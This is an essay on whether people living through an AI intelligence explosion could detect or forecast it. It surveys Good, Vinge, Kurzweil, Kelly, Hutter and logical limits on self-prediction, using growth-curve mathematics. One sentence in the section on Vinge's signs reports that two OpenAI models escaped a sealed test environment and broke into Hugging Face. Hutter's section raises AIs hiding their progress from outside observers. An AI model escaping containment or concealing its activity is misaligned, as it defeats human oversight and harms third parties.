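# Measuring and Predicting an Intelligence Explosion from Inside It

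## What an intelligence explosion is, and three claims about measuring it

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Better systems do that work faster, which produces still better systems sooner, until something stops the loop. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and for decades it was discussed mostly by philosophers, economists and science-fiction writers. By late 2026 it has become a practical matter, as AI companies report that their systems do much of their research work and governments face calls to prepare for an explosion, though nobody has defined what would count as its start. It is unclear whether people living through an explosion could detect it or predict its course, and how much of the world they would have to measure to do either.

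### Where the idea comes from

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) considers a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine by the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the argument doesn't depend on the date.

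Whether the loop explodes depends on how much better each new machine is and how long each round of design takes. Good's premises imply that a machine could design a better one, but they don't fix either quantity. If every round brought half the improvement of the one before, capability would approach a ceiling. If every round took twice as long as the one before, progress would slow down without ever stopping. Good didn't claim to see far ahead. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

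An older remark about accelerating technology does not mention thinking machines. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay on his fellow mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of the conversation.

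Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the two ideas. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) defines the essence of the Singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, networks or enhanced people. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy that change would then be fast. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test changes in the world itself. Humans can run tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such tests faster still would be ahead of us in the same way that we are ahead of animals. Vinge offered only analogies for the months after its arrival. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", and he thought the triggering event would probably surprise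 even the researchers involved.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a singularity by extrapolation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he treated technology as an evolutionary process in which each stage supplies better tools for making the next, so that progress grows exponentially and the exponent itself rises. He estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years. (Doubling every decade would take about 30 years, but Kurzweil also says the acceleration is speeding up.) He based this partly on a chart of historical milestones that critics have attacked. There is also no instrument for measuring his unit, a "year of progress at today's rate".

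### Three meanings of "singularity"

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine senses in which people used the word "singularity", falling into three main groups. LessWrong, a discussion site, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the same division. One group, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, uses the word to mean accelerating change, in which technology improves faster and faster for whatever reason. Another, which includes Vinge, means a prediction horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast remains better than a guess. This group thinks the horizon shrinks to almost nothing once minds smarter than ours run events. The third, which includes Good, means the intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI leads to better AI.

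These can occur separately, though people who expect one often expect all of them. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg reviews, modelled an economy in which machines become cheap enough to replace skilled workers. Its output doubles in months, partly because factories can make machines on demand while people have to grow up. Change accelerates in this model without an intelligence explosion, since no machine needs to be smarter than a human. Sandberg also describes a model of ordinary price-setting in which, for some parameter values, small uncertainties about the starting point grow exponentially until forecasts are useless. This model has a prediction horizon even though it includes no intelligent machines.

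The distinction matters because these claims need different evidence. Long-run data on population or output can test a claim that change has been accelerating. Sandberg doubts that such data can support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because both would come from a new cause rather than from an old process continuing. It is therefore useful to reserve "technological singularity" for the broader, older notion of a time when technical change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee, and "intelligence explosion" for the loop.

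### Level, rate, growth rate and acceleration

Much confusion about acceleration comes from mixing up four quantities. The level is how much of something there is at one moment. The rate is how much the level changes per year. The growth rate is the rate divided by the level, usually written as a percentage. Acceleration, in the physicist's sense, is the change in the rate from one year to the next.

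A constant growth rate gives a constant doubling time, which is about 70 years at 1 per cent a year and about 23 years at 3 per cent. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, gives these figures in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the university's CITP blog.

The table shows three hypothetical quantities that all start at 100. Each cell gives the level, with the gain and growth rate since the previous year in brackets.

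| Year | A: adds 10 a year | B: adds 10% a year | C: 1,000/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 (+10; 10%) | 110 (+10; 10%) | 111.1 (+11.1; 11.1%) |
| 2 | 120 (+10; 9.1%) | 121 (+11; 10%) | 125 (+13.9; 12.5%) |
| 3 | 130 (+10; 8.3%) | 133.1 (+12.1; 10%) | 142.9 (+17.9; 14.3%) |
| 8 | 180 (+10; 5.9%) | 214.4 (+19.5; 10%) | 500 (+166.7; 50%) |
| 9 | 190 (+10; 5.6%) | 235.8 (+21.4; 10%) | 1,000 (+500; 100%) |

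After three years the levels are still so close that a crude instrument might not distinguish them, but after nine years the difference is obvious. The growth rates diverge from the start. Detecting that divergence requires measuring the levels precisely enough to calculate how they change over time, and those changes are noisier than the levels themselves.

Quantity B shows why the word "acceleration" is misleading. B gains more every year, so a physicist would call it accelerating, but its growth rate and doubling time stay constant. Only C grows faster than exponentially, meaning its growth rate rises and each doubling takes less time than the last. Computing power has grown at least exponentially for decades, so if exponential growth were enough for an intelligence explosion, the whole computer age would qualify. The term therefore has to imply a rising growth rate.

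Exponential growth has the form x(t) = x₀e^(gt), where the growth rate g is constant, and it is finite at every date. Quantity C follows x(t) = k/(T − t), with k = 1,000 and T = 10. Its growth rate is 1/(T − t), which equals x/k, so it grows faster in percentage terms as it gets bigger. Each doubling takes half of the time left before T. The first takes 5 years, the next 2.5, then 1.25, and infinitely many fit into ten years. The formula gives infinity at T, and a date like this is called a finite-time singularity.

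Both curves follow the equation x′ = g·x^φ, where x is knowledge and the exponent φ determines the shape of growth. When φ = 1, growth is exponential. When φ is above 1, x reaches infinity at a finite date, and when φ is below 1, the proportional growth rate x′/x falls as x rises. Curve C has φ = 2.

Nothing real becomes infinite, which was Felten's first reason for scepticism. A literal singularity needs doubling times that shrink to zero, and he could think of virtually nothing in nature or human affairs that grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed this in the comments, writing that over the long run population growth had climbed tenfold at a time, from 0.001 per cent a year to 1 per cent. He agreed that growth rates can't rise for ever, but asked whether there was room left for 10 per cent a year, or 100. That seems the better question. Kurzweil, too,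 expected growth rates to stay finite, "albeit extraordinarily large". Sandberg compares the infinities in growth equations with those in the theory of gravity, where they mark the limit of the theory's application. A model that reaches infinity in 2040 can fit the years before it well, but it can't describe 2040 itself, because some factor that the equation leaves out must take over first.

Details that an observer would struggle to measure can determine whether growth reaches infinity, and when. Sandberg gives two similar growth laws as an example. If the growth rate is 1 + log x, the solution starting from x = 1 is exp(e^t − 1), which grows very fast but stays finite. If the rate is 1 + (log x)², the solution is exp(tan t), which reaches infinity at about t = 1.57. Yet at t = 1 the second curve is lower, at 4.7 against 5.6, so someone comparing levels then would pick the wrong curve as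 the one heading to infinity.

Sandberg also reports a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, that is close in spirit to Good's argument. In it, the research community consists of people and machines. The community grows with the money spent on AI times the computing power that a dollar buys, and as it grows, that computing power doubles faster. The amount of warning depends heavily on spending, even though the feedback loop is the same. If computing power per dollar is doubling every four years when machines come near human problem-solving ability, the model reaches infinity in under five years from that point at one level of spending, in about eleven years at a tenth of it, and in more than twenty-one at a hundredth.

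### Three claims and four tasks

The case against measuring or predicting an explosion from inside tends to bundle three claims:

1. People inside an acceleration cannot see it.
2. People inside it cannot predict its course.
3. Measuring it would require the rate of change of everything.

The three claims should be judged separately. A person on a sledge can feel it speeding up without knowing where it will stop or surveying the whole mountain.

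An inside observer belongs to the system being measured, and their instruments, concepts and speed of thought may change along with it. Vinge, for example, noted as a sign of the approaching Singularity that radical ideas had taken decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing in the 1960s, and now took about eighteen months. He added that perhaps he was just losing his imagination as he got old. He was measuring the change by his own judgment, which might also have changed. Kurzweil argued more generally that people can miss an acceleration they are living through, because they get used to the pace around them and because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has objected that such a curve looks the same from every point on it, so no moment stands out as the take-off. But Kurzweil also plotted the data on a logarithmic scale,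 which suggests he thought people inside the acceleration could learn to see it.

Vinge and Kurzweil disagree more openly about prediction. Vinge described an opaque wall across the future, while Kurzweil answered that people have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life beyond it. Vinge could still forecast the event itself while believing that what followed was unknowable. He gave a window of dates for its arrival and named signs of its approach, such as automation moving into higher and higher-level jobs. He also named a sign that it was not coming, which was hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work.

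No single author makes the full claim that everything must be measured, though some make parts of it. Kurzweil held that the Singularity would come from the interplay of many technological revolutions and not from computing alone, which seems to call for measuring all of them. But to track computing, he chose one number, calculations per second per unit cost. The usual compromise is an index, which weights many measurements and combines them into a single number, but whoever builds it has to justify the weights.

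"Measuring" and "predicting" also cover four different tasks. The first is to notice that an acceleration is under way, which requires a reliable time series and a test for a change in its growth rate. The second is to attribute the acceleration to AI, which is difficult because growth can accelerate for other reasons. Kurzweil's equations make computing power grow faster than exponentially by assuming that spending on computation rises exponentially, with no machine doing any research. An AI system that designs better AI could also accelerate growth, so the curve alone isn't enough to tell whether AI or more money and chips caused the acceleration.

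Good and Vinge each gave dates for the onset of an intelligence explosion, the time when AI-driven acceleration begins to sustain itself. Good's date has passed and Vinge's window runs for four more years, but neither forecast can be scored cleanly without a working definition of onset, and there is no agreed one. A government that wants to prepare has the same problem, since it cannot write a trigger into a plan if nobody can say which value of which measure would indicate onset.

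People still attempt the last job, forecasting what follows, though Vinge thought it hopeless. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. It lists consequences that include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races for resources beyond Earth. It expects the decisions to come in quick succession and to be hard to reverse. If that is right, a government that waits for statistical certainty before it acts may miss its chance to make some of them.

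## Whether people inside an acceleration can see it

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who objected to Kurzweil's curves, made the best-known argument that people can't see an acceleration from inside it. He published *The Singularity Is Always Near* on his site The Technium in 2006 and reposted it twenty years later with a note calling the technological singularity an ongoing illusion. "It will always appear as if it is about to happen," he wrote, even if the shift has already passed.

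The essay makes two independent arguments about what an inside observer can see. The first is that an exponential curve looks equally steep from every point on it, so the take-off always seems to be happening now. The second is about systems that move to a new level of organisation, as our ancestors did when they began to speak. Kelly thinks that only someone who has reached the new level can recognise the move.

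### Why an exponential has no take-off

Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years, and someone plots its last hundred years on a square chart with today's value at the top. The value was half that height ten years ago, a quarter twenty years ago and an eighth thirty years ago. In general, x(t − s)/x(t) = e^(−gs), where g is the growth rate, so the ratio depends on how many years s the observer looks back but not on the date t. People who drew this chart in 1800, 1900 and 2000 would all get the same curve, with a long flat stretch followed by a climb that steepens to about 82 degrees at the right edge.

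Kelly illustrates the point with drawings by Philip Winston, from a post called *The Singularity is Always Steep*. In the first drawing, the curve appears to turn vertical thirty years ahead. If Winston extends the curve by another ten years and redraws it, the part that looked vertical becomes part of the flat stretch, and a new vertical part appears at the edge. The same thing happens on the square chart. The point where the slope is now 82 degrees will have a slope of only 41 degrees on a chart drawn thirty years later, and 12 degrees on one drawn fifty years later. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line, so no part is steeper than the rest.

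Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same image in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025. He wrote that the curve of technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

The arithmetic is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Kelly's. An exponential curve has no take-off, so nobody on it can find one. They can still measure the growth rate and see that it is constant.

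Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event, and said he had never meant a point of infinity. His metaphor was the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but large enough to make it hard to see past the horizon. He also argued that a smooth curve can have very different consequences at different heights. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year and kept doubling to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same pattern of doubling took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed the world.

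By Kurzweil's figures, the network grew about a thousandfold in those ten years, or one doubling a year, so its growth rate hardly changed. But it grew relative to the world's population, which wasn't doubling every year. An observer can therefore notice when a network reaches a tenth of humanity, or when a machine passes a human expert at some task, by comparing it with a fixed outside benchmark, even if growth is perfectly exponential throughout.

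Kelly also relied on one of Kurzweil's charts, *Countdown to Singularity*. It plots the time between major events in the history of life and technology against how long ago they happened. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall near a straight line. Kevin Drum, who wrote for the *Washington Monthly*, extended the line to the present, which seemed to show the singularity happening now. Kelly added that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have placed the singularity in 1800. Kurzweil said the extension was invalid because such a line can be continued only when the time axis is linear.

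The geometry supports Kurzweil here. Each equal step along a logarithmic axis of years before the present divides the remaining years by the same factor, so the line approaches the present without ever reaching it. The "present" is whatever date the chart counts back from. Franklin could even have noticed the mistake. Suppose the gaps between events had been shrinking in proportion to the time left before 2000. On a chart counting back from 1800, the ancient events would still have fallen on a straight line, because 200 years hardly matter against a million, but the recent ones would have strayed from it. An event in 1700 came 100 years before 1800 but 300 years before 2000, so the gaps around it would have been three times as long as the line implied.

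Gaps between milestones that shrink in proportion to the time left are characteristic of faster-than-exponential growth, and the steepness argument doesn't apply to that kind of growth. Whether those milestones measure anything is a separate problem.

### What successive doublings reveal

On the curve x = k/(T − t), each doubling takes half of the time left before T. An observer with 20 years left has just seen a doubling that took 20 years, because it began with 40 years left. The next will take 10 years and the one after it 5. The time left always equals the length of the doubling that has just ended, so an observer who knows the shape of the curve can calculate T from past growth.

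The table shows what observers at four dates on this curve would find. The last two columns give past levels as a share of the level on the observer's date.

| Years left before T | Length of last doubling | Length of next doubling | Level 10 years earlier | Level 20 years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 years | 20 years | 80% | 67% |
| 20 | 20 years | 10 years | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 10 years | 5 years | 50% | 33% |
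| 5 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 33% | 20% |

An observer needs to see at least two doublings to tell that doublings are getting shorter. An exponential that doubles every ten years would show 50% and 25% in the last two columns of every row. With ten years left, an observer could easily mistake the curve for that exponential, since the level ten years earlier was half of today's in both cases. The difference appears twenty years back, when the level was 33% of today's on the curve and 25% on the exponential.

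The method also works for other faster-than-exponential curves of the form x′ = g·x^φ, where φ is above 1. Each doubling takes q = 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before, so after a doubling of length d, the remaining doublings together take dq + dq² + dq³ + … = dq/(1 − q). For φ = 2, q is one half and the time left is d, as before. For φ = 1.5 the time left is about 2.4d, and for φ = 1.1 it is about 14d. As growth gets closer to exponential, small errors in real data can change the estimate of T greatly. For φ = 1.1, q is about 0.93, and an observer who measured it as 0.95 would put the time left at 19d.

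The steepness argument therefore fails for the only kind of growth that would count as an intelligence explosion. But an observer who sees the acceleration may still have little warning. Someone who notices the shortening after two doublings on the φ = 2 curve has 20 years left before T if those doublings took 40 and 20 years, but only one year if they took two years and one year. The observer also can't tell from the doubling times when growth will leave the curve, as it must at some point before T.

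The test also needs a quantity whose doublings mean something. With a test score, the choice of scale can create or remove an explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter imagines chess programs that improve steadily towards perfect play. If perfect play counts as 1 and the program at time t has intelligence t, the score climbs to 1 and nothing explodes. Scoring the same programs by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, gives 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program just short of perfection is only a little worse than a perfect one. Doubling times are safest for things with a natural unit, such as people, dollars or calculations per second.

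### Recognising a change of level

Kelly thinks the argument about levels is the more important one. From a neuron's viewpoint, he writes, the growth from a few neurons to an alert mind would seem a slow and continuous gathering of neurons, even though the mind is unimaginable at that level. He thinks language and writing arrived in the same way. To show how odd it would have been to notice, he imagines people round a campfire 100,000 years ago. One of them announces, "Hey, you guys, we are TALKING!", and another asks whether he has been drinking. Kelly says the scene could never have happened. Esther Dyson, a technology writer and investor, gave him the more familiar example of waking from a dream. A dreamer doesn't know that waking is possible, but can understand what happened after waking up.

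If the argument is about how life feels from day to day, Kelly may well be right. Altman expects that living through the singularity will probably feel "impressive but manageable". But a feeling of normality is poor evidence that nothing is accelerating, because experiments with software developers suggest that people can misjudge even their own working speed. Kelly accepts that the acceleration will show. "Sure, things will speed up, but that will only hide the real change," he writes, and by "the real change" he means a change in the rules of the game. Under the argument about levels, people could therefore measure the rate of progress and still miss what it leads to.

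The campfire story is mainly about concepts, since its speaker can't announce the arrival of language unless he already has words for words. That is a good reason to think the first speakers didn't know what they had started. It applies less well to people who have been discussing an intelligence explosion since Good described one in 1965 and can look for the loop before it starts. Kelly could answer that the real change will be something nobody has thought to name. Nobody can rule that out, but it wouldn't show that people can't recognise an intelligence explosion.

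Instruments weaken the argument further, because they can record an event that nobody present understands. Sleepers can't watch themselves wake up, but electrodes on the scalp can record the change as it happens, and a technician can read the trace. The people round the campfire kept no records, but people today can take dated measurements of computing power, research output or machine performance and interpret them once they have better concepts. Kelly himself expects us to recognise slowly that we have had new tools of perception for a while. How much that delay matters depends on how fast events are moving. Waiting ten years to understand the printing press did little harm, but with the same delay, people would not recognise a two-year explosion until years after it had ended.

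In the comments on the 2026 repost, a reader separated the two arguments, objecting that a phase transition, in which the rules of coordination change abruptly while some underlying variable changes smoothly, has nothing to do with the rate of change. A commenter who appears to be Kelly accepted this, admitted confusing the transition with the intelligence explosion that might cause it, and agreed that a phase transition could come any day. If the reader is right, an observer who tracks only growth rates may miss the transition, and one who sees a transition can't infer from it that growth has sped up.

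### Vinge's signs

Vernor Vinge thought the world after the Singularity was unknowable, but he expected its arrival to be easy to recognise. The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be ‘very obvious’* (2011) reports that he named two signs in a video interview that year. Things would begin to happen that no human could explain, or you would meet people who claimed that the Singularity had happened and who could demonstrably outperform you in everything. He joked that if 2070 came without a Singularity, enthusiasts would still insist that it had happened and you never noticed.

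In *time will tell*, the interviewer Richard Marshall suggested to Vinge that the Singularity may already have happened without our noticing, just as ants haven't noticed us. Vinge thought it would be "strikingly evident" even if the comparison with ants was apt. If it came through enhancement of human minds, he said, you might wake up with a proof of the Riemann Conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, that seemed as obvious as balancing a chequebook had a few weeks before. He conceded that a Singularity made purely of AI might be harder to perceive, especially if the AIs wanted to hide it. But he saw no strong reason for them to be secretive, and he expected spectacular physical effects and inventions that no ordinary human understood.

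Vinge's signs are more useful than a general sense that life is speeding up, because other people can check some of them. Outperformance is the better sign, since an examiner can give people and machines the same tasks. Unexplained events are weaker evidence, because experts often fail to explain things for ordinary reasons. Both signs also come late, because they would show that superhuman intelligence already existed. An observer could learn little from them about the date of onset.

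Vinge was less confident about the beginning in an earlier talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005). He distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose exact beginning and end might be "a matter of debate", from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. He compared the warning signs of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. In a 2008 passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he described how a hard takeoff might start, with researchers exploring variations on their theory until they get one experiment right and the result transforms the world within hours. An event can therefore be obvious once it has happened and still be impossible to date or foresee.

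Recent disagreement is consistent with a soft takeoff, though it doesn't show that one is under way. On 25 July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about what comes after superintelligence. Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics at the University of Sydney, argued in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that he was wrong. Disagreement among informed people counts against Altman by the standard of Vinge's later interviews. The 2005 talk implies that the early years of a soft takeoff would look like this, but so would a period in which nothing unusual had begun, so asking more insiders for their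 impressions won't settle the question.

### The view from outside, the view from inside and the clock

Hutter gives a different argument that an intelligence explosion might go unobserved. He divides observers into outsiders, who are biological humans thinking at normal speed, and insiders, who are software minds living in a simulated world and taking part in the acceleration. He also distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, because running a mind faster does not necessarily make it smarter.

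What outsiders see depends on whether the explosion is outward or inward. In an outward explosion, more and more matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency. People would almost certainly notice, since they would soon be competing with the machines for resources. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, and outsiders gradually lose track of what is happening inside. At first they can record events and study them in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Later their recorders are too slow, and they can monitor only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties. Hutter adds that efficient minds have reason to compress their information, and that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. He doubts that outsiders would still associate what they saw with intelligence.

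One of the responses in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* went further and predicted that those who passed through a singularity would be out of view and that most of humanity would barely be aware of it. Hutter's coarse measurements suggest a limit to this, because outsiders would still be able to tell from a rising temperature or power demand that something was speeding up, even if they couldn't tell what it was.

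Insiders can follow events, but if extra computing power speeds up their minds and their whole environment equally, they notice no change. A thought that used to take one tick of the simulated clock still takes one tick. They could detect the acceleration only by observing the outside world, which would seem to slow down. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants instead, no individual becomes faster or cleverer, though the society as a whole may develop more quickly.

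A short argument by Yudkowsky, which Hutter quotes, shows that the shape of the growth depends on the clock used to measure it. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because researchers need two years of work to double it, and that AIs with human ability take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But each doubling still takes the AIs two years of subjective time, so growth that is faster than exponential by the calendar is only exponential by their own clock. The calendar curve obeys x′ = x²/k. If thinking speed is proportional to x, each calendar year contains x times as much subjective time, so the growth per unit of subjective time is only x/k. For anyone who uses the subjective clock, the doublings no longer shorten in a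 way that reveals T, and Kelly's steepness argument is right again.

Observers can detect the acceleration with a clock that doesn't speed up along with them. People already have such clocks in atomic vibrations, the Earth's rotation, and any process the acceleration doesn't affect, such as a child growing up. Hutter's insiders would miss the acceleration only if everything around them sped up equally and they couldn't observe anything outside, which is a much stronger condition than living through fast change.

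Even software researchers would probably not meet that condition, because thinking can speed up while experiments and factories do not. Hutter notes that when only the agent speeds up, its surroundings seem to slow down, and it has more time to think between observations. An AI researcher that thought ten times faster would spend 300 subjective days waiting for a 30-day experiment, and that wait would be a sign of the acceleration.

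The practical danger for people is measuring progress against something that is also speeding up. Suppose each generation of AI models improves on the last by the same factor, while the time between generations keeps halving. On a logarithmic chart, this progress would form a straight line when plotted against model generations, but would curve upwards when plotted against calendar dates.

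## Logical and practical limits on predicting a system one belongs to

People who can measure an acceleration may still be unable to predict where it will lead. Several writers have argued that logic alone prevents anyone from predicting a system they belong to, however good their instruments are. These logical limits matter little to someone who wants only a growth rate with an error range. The practical limit is more serious, because small measurement errors can grow until a forecast is no better than a guess, and this problem gets worse as change speeds up.

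### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper believed he had refuted, for strictly logical reasons, the idea that anyone can predict the course of history. His proof appears in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. Its core has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
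2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Nobody can predict the full content of future knowledge, because predicting it would require already having it. Suppose a researcher in 2026 predicts that someone will discover a particular AI training method in 2028. If the prediction describes the method well enough for others to use it, the researcher has already discovered it, and the 2028 date is wrong. If it doesn't, the researcher has predicted that a discovery will happen but not what it will be.

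This argument holds for the content of discoveries, but a growth rate measures their amount. A patent office can forecast how many applications it will receive next year without knowing any of the inventions. Popper accepted that science can exclude some outcomes even when it can't narrow them down to one, and a forecast with an error range does little more than that. Such a forecast also doesn't have to present anything as inevitable. An article on Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Marx, one of Popper's targets, which holds that he described tendencies and made no unconditional predictions.

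Popper could answer that the amount of progress depends on the content of the discoveries, since one discovery may speed up all the research that follows. How much this matters depends on whether progress comes from many small discoveries or a few large ones. Suppose discoveries are independent and each adds one unit of progress on average, give or take one. A year with 100 discoveries then brings about 100 units, give or take 10, so a forecaster can predict the total without knowing what any of them will be and usually be off by about 10 per cent. With four discoveries, the typical error is 50 per cent. If an intelligence explosion depended on a single insight, its timing would be very hard to predict, however carefully people measured the rest of research.

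Another of Popper's arguments, quoted by Farnam Street, is harder to answer because it concerns testing. Nobody can test a law of development by observing one unique process, just as watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, won't help anyone foresee the butterfly. AI has only one history, so forecasters can't check a law of intelligence explosions against earlier cases. They can check parts of it, because each new generation of models is another test of how much improvement a given amount of research and computing power brings. Similarly, someone who weighed the caterpillar every day could forecast its weight for tomorrow quite well. But that forecast would fail when the caterpillar stopped eating and became a pupa, and people most want to know about breaks of that kind in advance.

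### What Breuer and Wolpert proved

Popper wrote about people and their discoveries, but a related limit applies to any observer, human or not. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) showed that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system it belongs to. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change.

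The proof makes the modest assumptions that the system includes something besides the observer and that whatever the observer learns shows up in the observer's own state after the measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* describes this as a map from each state of the measuring apparatus to the states of the whole system compatible with it. Breuer proved that, under reasonable assumptions, no such map can distinguish all states of the whole system from one another. For classical systems, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes this limit to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways to vary) than the whole system.

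Suppose a room has five switches, and three of them serve as the observer's memory. The memory has 8 possible settings and the room has 32, so on average each memory setting has to stand for four states of the room. Adding a sixth switch as extra memory gives the memory 16 settings, but the room then has 64 states, so the observer is no closer to a complete description.

Breuer's theorem concerns a system's present state, but it also limits prediction, because an exact forecast generally needs an exact starting point. The theorem doesn't stop an observer from recording a summary of that state. For example, one memory switch can record whether either of the switches outside the memory is on. Statisticians can calculate a country's output even though they belong to its economy and their salaries form part of the total. A growth rate is also a summary, shared by a vast number of different states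 of the world.

*Undecidable classical properties of observers* shows, with a proof close to Breuer's, that observers may have a high probability of observing many properties perfectly but can't observe whether they have done so. A second observer could check the first but would then face the same problem. An independent auditor of an AI company's figures can therefore catch mistakes but can't provide certainty.

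*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) deals with prediction directly. Its proof starts from the set of all histories the universe could have under its laws of physics. A device in this universe has a setup, which includes its program and the question it is asked, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device "infers" a quantity if, for each value the quantity could take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. The guarantee has to hold in every history in which the device has that setup. This definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction, and assumes nothing about how the device works.

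Wolpert showed that for every such device, there is a yes-or-no question it cannot reliably answer. The simplest is "Will you answer no?" If the device answers yes, it is wrong because it didn't answer no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because it did.

Wolpert turned this into a question about the physical future. In a deterministic universe, the laws of physics determine which states will follow, a year from now, from all the present states in which the device displays "yes". The device is then asked whether next year's state will lie outside that set. If it answers yes, the state will be inside the set, and if it answers no, the state will be outside, so the device is wrong either way. Neither more computing time nor writing the correct answer into the program helps. Wolpert concluded that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to claim that someone with enough knowledge of the present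 could predict the future without error.

Wolpert's theorem rules out a device that is infallible on every question, but he also proved that for any one quantity with at least two possible values, there is a device that infers it. His impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out predicting next year's rate of AI progress, although mathematical possibility doesn't show that anyone could build a machine to do it.

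Wolpert's result about pairs of predictors may be closer to the situation of rival AI companies. If any setup of one device is compatible with any setup of the other, the two cannot both infer each other. Two companies that tried to predict each other's decisions infallibly could not both succeed, however clever they were, but both could still do better than chance. Wolpert measured accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. In a simple case where each device has two equally likely setups, chosen independently, the product of their accuracies cannot exceed 1/4. Both devices can reach 1/2 by answering one of two questions perfectly and guessing at the other, which makes them right 75 per cent of the time on average.

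Neither Breuer's theorem nor Wolpert's rules out a forecast that AI research output has an 80 per cent chance of growing by 20 to 40 per cent next year. Breuer's allows it because the forecaster doesn't need to distinguish every state of the world, and Wolpert's allows it because the forecaster expects to be wrong one time in five. (Wolpert suggested extending his framework to devices that infer probabilities, but left this for later work.) A forecast that logic permits may still be a bad one. To justify the 80 per cent, the forecaster has to make many such forecasts and be right about four times in five.

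### Predicting the outcome without the moves

Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what will happen after greater-than-human intelligence arrives resembles Popper's argument. To predict exactly what a smarter mind will do, a person would have to find the same solutions it does. Anyone who could do that consistently would be just as smart, at least at those problems.

Yudkowsky replies that people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their levels of skill apart from the moves. He would guess either player's next move the same way, by picking whatever looked best to him, but he expects Kasparov to win. The same applies to a strong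 chess program, which can beat people who can't predict its moves.

Anyone can use two chess players' ratings to predict their average scores against each other, without knowing the moves or even the rules. Under the standard formula, a player rated D points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points a game, counting a draw as half a point. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91.

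In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reader objected that we can often predict an overall result without predicting each step, even when no intelligence is involved. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but the share of heads in many tosses will be close to half. This is a fair objection to treating the pattern as a mark of intelligence, but it helps the case for forecasting. A forecaster may be able to rely on averages, as with the coin, or on a skilled player's pursuit of a known goal, as with Kasparov. Both apply to some extent in AI research, where researchers run many separate experiments and companies deliberately try to make their systems more capable.

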